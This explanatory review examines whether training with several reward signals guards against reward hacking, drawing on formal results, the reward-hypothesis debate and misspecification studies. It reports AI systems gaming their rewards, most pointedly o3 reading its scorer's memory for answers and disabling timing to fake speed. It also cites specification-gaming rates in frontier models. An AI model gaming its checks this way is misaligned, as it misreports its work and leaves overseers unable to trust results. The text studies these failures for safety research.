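# Reinforcement learning with several reward signals as a defence against reward hacking

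## What reward hacking is and what a reward vector is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earned more reward. Reward hacking occurs when the system learns to raise its reward in a way that does not serve its designers' purpose. One proposed remedy is to score behaviour with several reward signals instead of one, so that the reward becomes a list of numbers, called a reward vector. The hope is that a trick that raises one score will lower another, or at least leave it unchanged.

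### Policy, reward and return

At each step the system observes a state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. It chooses actions using a *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text, though many training methods treat a whole answer as one action. The *return* is the total reward collected over time, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return, and training adjusts the policy to increase J(π).

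*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The designers want a tidy house, but the learning algorithm has access only to the reward. If the reward measures visible clutter, the robot can earn it by stuffing things into the wrong cabinets and under tables. The tidy house is the *true objective*, and the clutter score is the *proxy reward*.

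Language models have the same gap. Their proxies come from human ratings, from the ratings of other models, or from programs such as unit tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes all of these as lossy compression, because they combine many criteria, including truthfulness, tone and safety, into one score. Very different behaviours, such as giving a valid proof and fabricating an argument, can then get the same score.

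### Two cases

The best-known example of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not directly for completing it, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, timing each pass to knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a case of reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only if it takes a special form, in which the added rewards cancel out around a loop, whereas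 the agent gained points on every lap of the lagoon.

Unlike the boat's policy, which had no notion of what a race was, language models have such notions and still hack. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program o3 wrote searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation that the scorer needed to measure running time, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no each time. Because o3 earned no reward for its score on METR's tests, METR infers that earlier training had rewarded this sort of cheating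 and that the habit carried over.

Dharna and colleagues would classify these two cases differently. In the boat race, the reward described the goal poorly. In the programming test, it was fair to ask for fast and correct code, but the environment had a weakness that let the program access its own scorer.

o3 is not an outlier. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended, such as inventing a summary of an article whose file was empty. ("Specification gaming" is a near-synonym of reward hacking.) Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. The paper also compares four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and reports that the rate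 of specification gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. Some of that rise may be due to greater competence, since the earlier versions had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take two reward functions, one standing for the true objective and one for the proxy, and let J₁ and J₂ be the values they assign to policies. The two are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

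J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2). A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms has a higher proxy score but a lower true value than another. A proxy that includes every room can still be hackable if it weights them wrongly. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy gives 1 for each room, cleaning the attic and bedroom has a higher proxy score than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1) but a lower true value (2.5 against 3).

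The safe proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act randomly. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. On average, this policy earns 1.5 under the true reward and 0.5 under the proxy, while cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both. The proxy therefore scores the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's value is a linear function of how often it visits each combination of state and action. If two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, they point in different directions in the space of visit frequencies, so some change in those frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other.

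This is a demanding standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy fails it if a harmful improvement exists anywhere, whether or not training would find it. Practically every proxy fails, so it is more useful to judge a defence by how far it makes harmful improvements rarer, harder to find or less rewarding.

The definition also excludes some behaviour that looks like hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a small text version of the boat race without stating its goal. GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single reward tile, and they present this as reward hacking. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove proper laps, averaged 24.07 on the visible reward against GPT-5-mini's 9.43, and it also did far better on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The loop therefore looks like a poor strategy by both measures, whereas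 the original boat earned a high reward by circling.

### Reward vectors, the Pareto front and the aggregation rule

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a starting point, a discount factor and a reward function R(s,a), which gives one number for taking action a in state s. The *multi-objective* version changes only the reward function: R(s,a) becomes a list of d numbers, one for each *reward channel*. Returns then add up channel by channel, so that a policy's return is itself a vector,

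**v** = **R**₀ + γ**R**₁ + γ²**R**₂ + …

Give the cleaning robot two channels, one counting rooms cleaned and the other counting breakages as negative points, and ignore discounting. Cleaning the bedroom without mishap earns (1, 0). Cleaning the kitchen and smashing a vase on the way earns (1, −1). Suppose four policies are available, with these totals:

| Policy | Rooms | Breakages | Sum, equal weights | Sum, breakages weighted 0.25 |
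|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Take care | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow and clumsy | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rushing and taking care each score higher on one channel, so the vectors alone do not determine which is better. They are enough to rank care above idleness and clumsiness, because switching from either to care is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one channel better and none worse. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no available policy improves on in this way. Here it contains rushing and taking care.

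To choose between those two, the designer needs an *aggregation rule*, a function that turns the vector into a single number or an ordering. The literature often calls it a utility function. The most common rule is the weighted sum. It picks care if breakages have the same weight as cleaned rooms, and rushing if they have a quarter of that weight. The choice switches at half the weight. Another rule is to exclude any policy that breaks something, then choose the one that cleans the most rooms. This picks care without any weights.

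With a weighted sum, the designer can reduce the reward vector to a single number at every step and run an ordinary algorithm on the result. This works because weighting each step's rewards and then adding them up gives the same total as adding first and weighting afterwards. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that non-linear rules have to act on the accumulated return instead, which complicates learning. However, a weighted sum is still a single-number reward, so the result of Skalse and colleagues applies to it in full.

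Suppose the household would give up one clean room to avoid one breakage, so that the equal-weights column is the true objective. A proxy that counts only rooms is hackable because switching from care to rushing raises it from 2 to 3 while the true value falls from 2 to 1. Adding the breakage channel at the right weight removes that hack. But suppose the channel counts only the shards a camera can see. A robot that rushes and sweeps the pieces under the rug then scores (3, 0), which is a Pareto improvement on every policy in the table, so any aggregation rule that respects Pareto improvements will rank it first. The Pareto front is computed from measured rewards, so errors in the measurements can make it wrong.

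### Two meanings of "several rewards"

A designer worried about the rug could install a second camera at floor level. That would also be a second reward channel, but it would serve a different purpose from scoring rooms and breakages separately.

The two cameras are *several measures of the same quality*. Each reports the true number of breakages plus its own error, so when they disagree, at least one is wrong. The second camera helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first; two cameras on the same shelf will both miss the shards. Rooms and breakages are *measures of different qualities*, so the room count can't be used to correct a faulty breakage count. Disagreement between them is normal and may reflect a real trade-off, for which the designer has to set weights or priorities.

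The same formula, such as taking the lowest score, can therefore mean different things. It is a form of caution when the channels are two estimates of one quality, because it uses the more pessimistic estimate. When the channels measure different qualities, the worst-scoring quality determines the whole reward, which is a judgment about what matters. In language-model training, several reward models that all predict how helpful a person would find an answer are like the cameras, while separate scores for accuracy and brevity are like the rooms and breakages. A reward can contain both kinds, with two measures of each of several qualities.

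### Where the proposal came from

Multi-objective reinforcement learning dates from the 1990s, and reward hacking was not its main concern. A typical problem is managing a reservoir for hydroelectric power, irrigation and flood protection. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe the usual alternative. An engineer assigns points and penalties to all the objectives, trains a policy, looks at what it does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. They call this "a semi-blind manual process" and object that it leaves the engineer to guess at trade-offs that the people affected should decide. They argue for keeping the objectives separate because this allows better-informed choices and clearer explanations, and because it can handle preferences that a sum cannot express or that change over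 time.

The link to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, came later. In 2018, Vamplew and four co-authors argued that treating alignment as a multi-objective problem might help where a single reward is hard to specify correctly. Researchers still disagree about whether a single numerical reward could be enough in principle.

Meanwhile, developers began training language models with multiple rewards for practical reasons. Vamplew and colleagues list a system with separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, another that balances harmfulness, helpfulness and humour, and a third with 19 objectives, including verbosity and honesty.

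Commercial models also combine incentives, and adding one can introduce a new hack. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its GPT-5-series models' habit of filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins to a reward signal that encouraged a playful "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal favoured answers with the creature words over answers to the same tasks without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin" in them. During training, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers produced without the Nerdy prompt, even though the signal did not apply to those answers. OpenAI eventually removed the signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. The other incentives had not curbed the habit, presumably because mentioning a goblin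 barely reduces an answer's accuracy or helpfulness.

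## Deciding whether one number can express the objective

A single reward can fail for two reasons. The measurements behind it may be poor, as with the camera that misses the shards under the rug, or the objective may be impossible to express as a single number, even with perfect measurements. Only the second is a reason in principle to replace the number with a vector. In the boat race, a single reward for finishing early would have expressed what the researchers wanted, so that failure was not of the second kind.

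### The argument that one number is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it, such as perception, language and social skill. For example, a squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals about the location. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game, yet it learned openings, endgames and how to balance attack and defence.

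Their reward is explicitly a *scalar*, or single number. They write that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions do not usually carry over to other problems.

Most of the paper is about which abilities arise from maximising a reward, rather than which goals a reward can express. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish their proposal from the older *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, one of the four authors, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. They also argue that the choice of reward matters little for intelligence. For example, a system that earned one point for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, invent quarrying tools, persuade people to help or build a pebble-collecting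 corporation.

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley compare that example to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a system that pursues one simple goal without limit, with disastrous results. A reward can make a system capable without making it do what its designers want.

### Changing priorities and strict priorities

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver and colleagues. They concede that a scalar could suffice for some abilities, such as imitation, but dispute that a weighted combination can stand in for several objectives.

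One objection to using a single number is that priorities can change. Suppose a household with a cleaning robot gives each breakage a quarter of the weight of each room cleaned, then inherits some porcelain and weights the two equally. A robot trained on the weighted sum has learned that rushing is worth 2.5 and taking care 2. It cannot work out from those figures that rushing is now worth only 1, so it needs new experience under the new reward. A robot that has learned separate values for rooms and breakages, (3, −2) for rushing and (2, 0) for taking care, can recalculate the sum immediately. This is a good argument for keeping the rewards separate during learning, but it does not show that a scalar is inadequate at any given moment, because one number expresses the household's priorities exactly both before and after the inheritance.

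Strict priorities are a more fundamental difficulty. Suppose the household wants as few breakages as possible, and considers the number of clean rooms only when choosing between policies with equally few breakages. This ordering is called *lexicographic*, because a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then by their second. A very large weight on breakages seems to imitate it. At 1,000 points per breakage, cleaning every room in an ordinary house would not make up for a broken vase.

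A weighted sum can't imitate a strict priority once breakages are a matter of chance. A policy with a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking something loses only 0.1 points on average, so a robot maximising the weighted sum will take that risk to clean one more room, while a robot following the strict priority will not. Raising the weight on breakages reduces the risk the robot will accept, but never to zero. However, few households would want the strict priority on reflection, because it would stop the robot from cleaning any room where it had the slightest chance of chipping a teacup. A designer who says "safety first" may mean that accidents should carry a large penalty, which a weighted sum can express.

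### A trade-off that no weights select

The remaining objection is that weighted sums miss some trade-offs altogether. Suppose three policies are available, with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two channels. Neither of the lopsided policies is a Pareto improvement on the compromise, so all three are on the Pareto front. With weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and at least one positive, the three policies score

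10w₁, 10w₂ and 4(w₁ + w₂).

The larger of the first two scores is always at least 5(w₁ + w₂), and the compromise scores only 4(w₁ + w₂), so it is never chosen. As a designer shifts weight from one channel to the other, the chosen policy jumps from one extreme to the other, and the designer might conclude that no compromise exists. Vamplew and colleagues describe policies like this compromise as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front. On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line joining the two extremes. A compromise worth (6, 6) would lie above the line, and equal weights would select it.

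Now toss a coin and follow one extreme policy if it lands heads and the other if it lands tails. On average this yields (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both channels. Whether it is actually better depends on what the designer values. Take the rule "the lower of the two scores counts". One can apply it to the average outcome or apply it to each single outcome and then take the average:

| Policy | Average outcome | Lower score of the average outcome | Average of the lower scores |
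|---|---|---|---|
| First extreme | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Second extreme | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between the extremes | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The third column shows the *utility of the average*, or scalarised expected return. The last column shows the *average utility*, or expected scalarised return. The two are always equal under a weighted sum, but under this rule they differ for the coin because every toss leaves one channel with no reward.

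Suppose the channels count the crates that a robot delivers to two shops each day. If both shops can store goods, tossing the coin every morning gives each shop an average of about five crates a day over the year, which is better than the compromise. If the channels instead score the accuracy and readability of a written answer, the compromise is better. With the coin, half the readers get an accurate answer that they cannot follow and the other half get a fluent answer that is wrong, and the average across readers doesn't help any of them.

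A weighted sum of reward signals can miss some trade-offs between them, whatever the weights. This matters when each outcome has to be acceptable by itself, or when the system isn't allowed to randomise. If only averages count and randomising is allowed, any policy that no weights can select is worse on every reward signal than some random mixture of other policies, so the designer loses nothing by missing it.

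*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows that weighting the channels may still not produce the right mixture of actions. In one example, an action loses one point on the main channel and gains one point on a second channel, which must average at least half a point. The best policy takes the action exactly half the time. If the second channel has less weight than the first, the weighted sum is highest when the system never takes the action, and if it has more weight, when the system always does. At equal weights every policy scores zero, so the reward does not favour the right one. Szepesvári adds that randomising is often hard to justify in practice. If what a customer sees or how a car drives is chosen at random, it is difficult to explain a decision or hold anyone accountable for it.

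### What the reward hypothesis requires

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals satisfy Sutton's hypothesis. They represent a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that yield different histories with given probabilities. Four of their five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

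- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, one is preferable or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B when the alternative outcome is the same.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

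The fifth axiom concerns time. Putting the same step t before two different histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ reproduce them through a utility u of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history h with step t placed in front. They have also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean. The reward here is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the latest step and not on what came before.

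The first four axioms alone guarantee a scalar reward, though it may depend on the entire past. They give every history a utility, and the reward for a step can be the amount by which it changes that utility. So when no Markov reward can express a goal, giving the system a memory of the relevant past solves the problem if the goal violates only the fifth axiom. If the goal violates any of the other four, no scalar reward will reproduce it.

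An example from the first group is the rule that a robot may keep left on both of two roads or right on both, but must not mix the two. If a Markov reward makes both consistent policies optimal, then left and right must each be optimal on each road, so the mixed policies are optimal too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) includes an abstract task with this structure as one example of what Markov rewards cannot express. It also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markov reward can express a given task and construct the reward if so. The driving rule becomes easy to express as a reward once the robot's state includes the side it chose on the first road.

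The "lower score of the average" rule belongs to the second group because it violates independence. The rule ranks (4, 4) above (10, 0). But mixing each of them half and half with (0, 10) gives averages of (2, 7) and (5, 5), which reverses the ranking. This is reasonable for the two shops, because the value of one more crate to the first shop depends on what it receives on other days. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on an average, such as a maximum average number of breakages, can violate independence and continuity in similar ways.

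Designers probably violate the completeness axiom most often. A designer who cannot say how many clean rooms a vase is worth has incomplete preferences, which a single reward cannot represent. With a vector of rewards, the designer can postpone that decision until the available policies are known.

The need to remember earlier steps rarely prevents a single reward from expressing a language model's objective, because the reward for a finished answer can depend on the whole answer. Objectives that concern many answers together are harder to express this way. For example, a developer may want to limit the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Whether one more refusal is acceptable then depends on how the model handles all the other requests.

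The theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists, and does not help anyone find or measure it. Even if a goal satisfies all five axioms, the system may still be trained on a proxy that it hacks.

### Rules that no Markov reward reproduces

Bowling and colleagues describe the general conditions, while Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine the rules that designers of multi-objective systems use. They consider rules that order policies by their average returns on the channels, and prove that a single Markov reward can produce the same ordering only if a weighted sum of the channels does too. A rule that is not equivalent to a weighted sum therefore cannot be expressed as a single Markov reward.

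This excludes strict priorities, maximising the lowest channel, counting how many channels reach a threshold, and maximising one channel subject to a minimum on another. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when one channel is the lowest under every policy, so the others never matter. An earlier workshop version of the paper was titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*.

The result depends on three assumptions:

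- The single reward has to work with the same states, actions and discount factor as the vector, so the designer may not add memory.
- The rule applies to average returns, which makes this a theorem about the utility of the average. It does not cover a designer who values each outcome separately. In the three-policy example, if each policy is a single action, a reward of 0, 0 and 4 for the three actions reproduces the last column of the table exactly.
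- The reward has to reproduce the ordering of all policies, not just identify the best one.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the problem is trivial without the last assumption. For any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 1 for the actions it would take and 0 for all others makes that policy optimal. They defend the assumption by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

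A system can hack its reward even when every reward channel is accurate, if the proxy ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. Suppose the true objective is the lower of two average returns and the proxy is their sum. Changing the average returns from (4, 4) to (10, 0) raises the proxy from 8 to 10 but lowers the true objective from 4 to 0.

Skalse and Abate's theorem extends a result that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the preferences of several people. Suppose each person's preferences and the combined preferences all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose also that the combined preferences rank two lotteries equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them, a condition known as *Pareto indifference*. Then the combined utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

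With channels in place of people, any rule that is not equivalent to a weighted sum must violate independence or Pareto indifference. The utility of the average violates independence, as in the shops example. The average utility violates Pareto indifference. The coin toss and a certain (5, 5) have the same average score on each channel, so Pareto indifference requires rating them equally, but the average lower score is 0 for the coin toss and 5 for the certain outcome. A designer who finds both conditions compelling should use a weighted sum. A designer who cares whether each reader gets a usable answer has a good reason to reject Pareto indifference.

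Skalse and Abate also consider attitudes to risk. Many people would take a guaranteed 5 points over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this caution by applying a curved utility function to the total. Skalse and Abate proved that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a curve across all possible histories. This is compatible with the earlier claim by Silver and colleagues that a scalar can represent risk-averse utilities, because in their framework the reward can depend on the whole history.

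Some goals are hard to express even with several reward signals. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring a robot to always be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it does so. In any one environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and base a reward on that list, but the list would be wrong in other environments. Adding a second ordinary reward signal does not help, because it also scores what the robot does rather than what it could have done.

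### Goals with different time horizons

In the multi-objective model of the previous section, all channels had the same discount factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, studied what happens when they do not. His example is a person who chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals with equal weights gives these values:

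| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values, and again prefers to play for one more day. If the person reasons this way every day, they play for ever, which is the worst plan in the table. A tutoring system that combined a pupil's enjoyment today with knowledge next year could put off the hard exercises in the same way.

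Pitis proved that no fixed combination avoids this in general. His proof requires each goal and the combination to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and to be *dynamically consistent*, meaning that preferences today about a choice tomorrow match the preferences that will hold tomorrow. It also requires Pareto indifference, a method that can handle any set of admissible goals, and that every goal make some difference to the result.

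From Harsanyi's theorem it follows that the combined value is a weighted sum with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Consistency over time gives the combination a discount factor of its own, γ. Comparing the value of a plan before and after one step then yields

w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ.

Since neither weight is zero, γ₁ and γ₂ must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that the goals may have different horizons.

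Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. After each day, the system multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. The weights start at 1 and become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work on the second day. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. The person therefore goes to work, as planned. The system has to store only one extra number per goal. However, the first day's priorities determine all later priorities, so Pitis proposes letting their influence fade gradually.

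The person in the example already had two separate reward channels and added them with fixed weights, so keeping the rewards in a vector would not by itself have prevented the procrastination. If all the goals have the same discount factor, the impossibility result no longer applies, and Pitis considers the weighted sum justified.

### Where the vector becomes a number

After Vamplew and his co-authors gave a talk on multi-objective learning in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". A sceptic could defend the remark by arguing that, to act, a system must put one option ahead of the others, and that anyone can express a ranking of finitely many options by giving each one a number. On this view, a reward vector only postpones the decision about how much each channel is worth.

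Vamplew and colleagues accept that the reward signals must be combined into a single number. In the design they favour, the system receives the whole reward vector and a utility function, and computes that number internally. They argue that it matters whether the signals are combined inside the system or before the reward reaches it.

A robot might be required to clean as many rooms as possible while keeping its breakage score above a threshold. A program that combines the reward vector into one number before the robot sees it cannot apply this rule until the robot has finished, because a late accident may still push the score below the threshold. The robot therefore receives no reward until the end, so it learns slowly. To choose well along the way, it also needs to know its running totals on both channels. Those totals contain most of the information in the vector, so there is little point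 in withholding the rest.

Combining the scores into one number in advance also determines which kind of average the system can maximise. A system whose reward is the lower score of each outcome receives 4 for the compromise and 0 for either result of the coin flip, so it cannot learn that the coin flip yields (5, 5) on average. A system that learns the score vectors can be set to maximise either the utility of the average scores or the average of each outcome's utility.

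The informed choices and clearer explanations that Hayes and colleagues want also depend on when a person chooses between priorities. If a system has learned several policies for different priorities, a person can choose after seeing what each one achieves. The system can also report, for instance, that a slightly slower route halved the risk of hitting someone.

Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that multi-objective learning generally needs more computation, and more still as the number of reward signals grows. But they report that, on some problems in their own work on avoiding side effects, tuning a single-reward system to behave safely was much harder and slower than tuning a multi-objective one.

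The sceptic is right that wherever the reward signals are combined into one number, the policy ends up maximising that number. A robot that adds up its reward signals internally therefore has just as much reason to sweep shards under the rug as one that receives only the total.

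## Working out which kinds of hacking more channels can prevent

In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that each objective in a reward vector can serve as a safeguard against the others. A system that pursues only human happiness might shut people in a "gilded cage", but it would lose reward for doing so if it had a second objective for their autonomy. Smith and colleagues say this works only if the designers identify all the fundamental objectives they care about. Whether another channel helps also depends on what is wrong with the existing reward.

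### Three ways a reward can fail

A proxy reward can leave out a quality that matters, measure it badly or give it the wrong weight. For example, the cleaning robot's reward could score only the rooms cleaned, rely on a camera that misses shards swept under the rug, or give breakages a quarter of the weight they deserve.

A channel for breakages fixes the omission if someone can measure breakages. Bad measurement is harder to fix. A second camera helps only if its blind spots are different from the first camera's. A channel for some other quality, such as electricity use, would discourage the sweeping only if sweeping used a lot of electricity. Extra channels don't correct wrong weights, and each new channel needs its own weight.

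Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy and recorded the true reward as well. Their own categories are slightly different, but the nine proxies can be grouped like this:

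| Fault in the proxy | Number of proxies | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a quality | 2 | 2 |
| Measures a quality badly | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Adds an unwanted quality | 1 | 0 |

One of the omissions was the political cost of epidemic restrictions. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions before the public could see many infections, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low but incurred that political cost. A reward channel for political cost would have addressed the omission directly.

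One of the bad measurements was average speed, used as a proxy for average commuting time on a motorway with a slip road. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled from merging, so traffic on the motorway never had to slow down while the cars on the slip road waited. The reward already had a second term that penalised acceleration, but this presumably did little to prevent the blocking, since a stationary car does not accelerate.

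Wrong weights look less harmful in this table, but four proxies are too few to be sure. One of the three that seemed harmless gave too little weight to smooth flying in Riverraid, and it lowered the true reward when Pan and colleagues trained the policy for longer.

### A quality with no channel

Suppose a policy has 9 units of effort to divide among the accuracy, clarity and completeness of its answers. Effort brings diminishing returns, so that the true value of the answers is the sum of the square roots of the three efforts. The best choice is an even split, which is worth 3√3, or about 5.20. If training rewards only some of the qualities, with equal weights, the policy moves all its effort to those:

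| Qualities rewarded | Effort on each quality | True value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9, 0, 0 | 3.00 |
| Two | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 |
| All three | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 |

Each added channel reduces the loss, but a policy that starts with the even split still ends up worse than it started unless the reward covers all three qualities.

The decline may not appear at first. Suppose training rewards accuracy and clarity, and the efforts on accuracy, clarity and completeness begin at 1, 1 and 7, for a true value of 4.65. As effort moves away from completeness, the true value rises to 5.20 at the even split and then falls to 4.24. A designer who examined only the early part of training would conclude that two channels were enough.

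Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed this problem in general. In their model, people's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world, while the proxy depends on only J of them and rises with each of those. Resources are limited, increasing any attribute uses more of them, and each attribute has a minimum value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if a system maximises the proxy and settles in some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise the system could slightly reduce a missing attribute, spend the freed resources on one the proxy includes and raise the proxy further.

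That outcome is not necessarily bad, but a second theorem gives conditions under which it is. One condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns ensure this, given some technical assumptions. The other condition is that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Under these conditions, maximising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

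Their example is a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only two of these. The system starts by ranking content by date or at random. Whichever two the designers reward, total utility eventually falls below its starting level.

Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem does not show that utility will actually fall, because the missing attributes may be unable to fall far enough. In the effort example, a policy cannot put less than zero effort into completeness, which limits the damage. The compactness condition also excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail in those cases too.

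Neth proposes a simpler condition under which maximising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they were at the start. Some attribute missing from the proxy must start above its lowest value, and every feasible state in which it is at its lowest must be worse than the starting state. The even split satisfies this condition if the reward leaves out completeness. A policy that begins with efforts of 8.5, 0.25 and 0.25 does not, because its answers are initially worth 3.92 and training on two channels raises this to 4.24. Incomplete coverage is therefore most dangerous for a system that already does well on the qualities without a channel, such as a language model that writes clearly when no channel rewards clarity.

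Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. First, if the system can hold every attribute missing from the proxy constant, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. Second, people can keep replacing the proxy so that it always rewards the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement as long as the steps are small and the system does not waste resources. With efforts of 1, 1 and 7, people would reward accuracy and clarity until all three efforts were equal, then stop.

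Neth replies that designers would have to measure every attribute at some point and know how much each one currently matters. Replacing the proxy may suit a designer who has many good measures but cannot use them all at once. It does not help with a quality that nobody can measure.

### What economists learned about paying for several tasks

Economists met the same problem in employment contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts, since either would have to cover every contingency to align the two parties perfectly. The closest precedent for reward channels is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which studies workers with several tasks, some harder to measure than others.

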